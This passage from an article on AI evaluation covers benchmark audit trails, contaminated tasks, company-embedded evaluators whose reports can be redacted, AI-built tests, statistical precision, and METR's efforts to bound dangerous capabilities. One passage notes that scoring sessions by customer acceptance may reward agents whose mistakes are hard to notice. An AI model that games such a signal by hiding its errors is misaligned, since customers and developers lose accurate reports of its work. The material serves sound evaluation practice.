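| Reform | Problem it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting repeated runs | Luck in a single run | Multiplies the cost and doesn't repair faulty tasks |
| Publishing trajectories | Cheating and runs that never reached the grader | Can put tasks and answers into future training data |
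| Publishing an audit trail | Faulty tasks and unreported leaks | Takes skilled reviewers a lot of time |
| Private or refreshed tasks | Models that have seen the answers | Outsiders can't check private tasks, and new tasks may differ in difficulty |
| Shared testing software | Differences between setups | One bug can affect every score |
| Evaluators inside companies | Evidence that only the company has | The company may restrict what they can publish |

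Ganhotra wants an audit trail published with every leaderboard score. It would cover how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, any details that the tests require but the instructions omit, what testers did to limit leaks, and what remains uncertain. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, testers would report both scores. Companies would have to do the same for their internal benchmarks.

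The second score can change how readers interpret a result. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, and an audit finds that 82 of them are faulty, including 31 that the agent passed. The agent's score is 80% on the full benchmark but 88% on the 418 sound tasks. A reader who saw only the first score would blame the agent for many failures that the benchmark caused.

Such audits are expensive but affordable for a large company. If five engineers, paid $50 an hour, each spent an hour on every one of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the review would cost about $183,000. Benchmarks with longer tasks would cost more to audit because reviewers would need more time to understand each task.

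An audit trail can show that answers have leaked, but it can't remove what models have already learned from them. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan tested models on two sets of short programming problems. The models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32–62.5%. Leaked answers are a plausible cause, though some of the gap may be because common problems are also easier.

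Fresh tasks are a more direct remedy. LiveCodeBench sorts coding problems by date, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. This works well for short problems, which people publish constantly. It is harder for week-long tasks, because each one needs a working environment, a grader and some measure of how long it takes a person. Changing the tasks also makes it harder to follow a trend, as METR found when its January revision changed the estimated time horizons of old models.

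Evaluators placed inside companies get evidence that no public benchmark contains. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

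The limits on publishing can be serious. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and describe in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement about which one is right.

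### Can AI build the tests?

AI already does some of the work of evaluation. For example, it wrote nearly all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data. Designers can also create long tasks with little effort by asking agents to rebuild existing software, as ProgramBench does. In April 2026, METR published early results from another such benchmark, MirrorCode, in which agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks. One task was to re-create a 16,000-line program.

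Agents have been less successful at deciding what to measure. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored the proposals. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says METR considered none of them useful. It also says METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Both results could be true, though they seem to conflict, if the bar is the standard for a competent proposal and a useful one has to do more. A competent proposal might describe a workable test that METR doesn't need because it already has a similar one. The ratings suggest improvement, but they have no fixed scale, so they can't show how soon agents might produce evaluations that METR would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

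Even if an AI designed a good evaluation, people would still have to do the slowest step, which is timing the tasks. An agent might write a 160-hour task in an afternoon, but someone would have to spend 160 hours on it to confirm that it takes that long. People would also have to check whether the task measures anything important. If an agent designs tests for similar agents, it may leave out skills that all of them lack.

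### Does the gap matter?

Developers can improve agents without precise public benchmarks because they have private tests and usage data. Suppose a company sends 50,000 randomly chosen work sessions to each of two agents, and both succeed about half the time. The difference between their success rates has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the company could easily detect a one-point improvement. The standard error would be about 2.2 points if each agent ran once on a 500-task benchmark.

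A company that used private session data to evaluate its agent would still need a way to tell which sessions succeeded. If it counts a session as successful whenever the customer accepts the work, it may reward agents whose mistakes are hard to notice. Customers also can't use the company's private data to compare its agent with a competitor's.

Very large improvements are visible even with poor measurements. The rise in the best Remote Labor Index score from 2.5% to 41.3% is too large to be luck, and ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in METR's human times barely affected its doubling time. Measurements over shorter periods are less reliable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's graph, points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, even though the newer model was obviously better.

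That comparison makes METR's data look weaker than they are, because comparing the two models task by task would remove much of the uncertainty. But the critique is right that METR's graph is a poor guide to changes over a few months.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. One degree Celsius is the same increase at any temperature, whereas five extra points on a benchmark may reflect a minor improvement or a huge one. If Lewis is right, a benchmark can support the claim that a new agent is better than an old one, but not the claim that progress is speeding up. METR tries to provide a more meaningful scale by measuring tasks by how long they take people, though Nguyen and Fithian found that the steps on this scale aren't all equal.

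The precision someone needs depends on the decision. A company choosing an agent can try the leading candidates on a few dozen of its own jobs. If the results are too close to tell apart, picking the slightly worse agent probably won't matter much. A developer claiming a two-point advance on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified needs sound tasks, matching setups and about nine runs of each agent.

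Ruling out a dangerous ability is harder. If an agent fails n independent tasks in a row, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 38 straight failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on an agent's success rate is 7.6%, and it takes 299 straight failures to bring that limit below 1%. Even a 1% success rate could be dangerous if someone can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Using the limit to judge what an agent can do also assumes that it failed because it lacked the ability, not because the testers gave it a poor scaffold or too small a budget.

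In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, so METR couldn't set a limit and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

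By September, METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on past trends and information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text.
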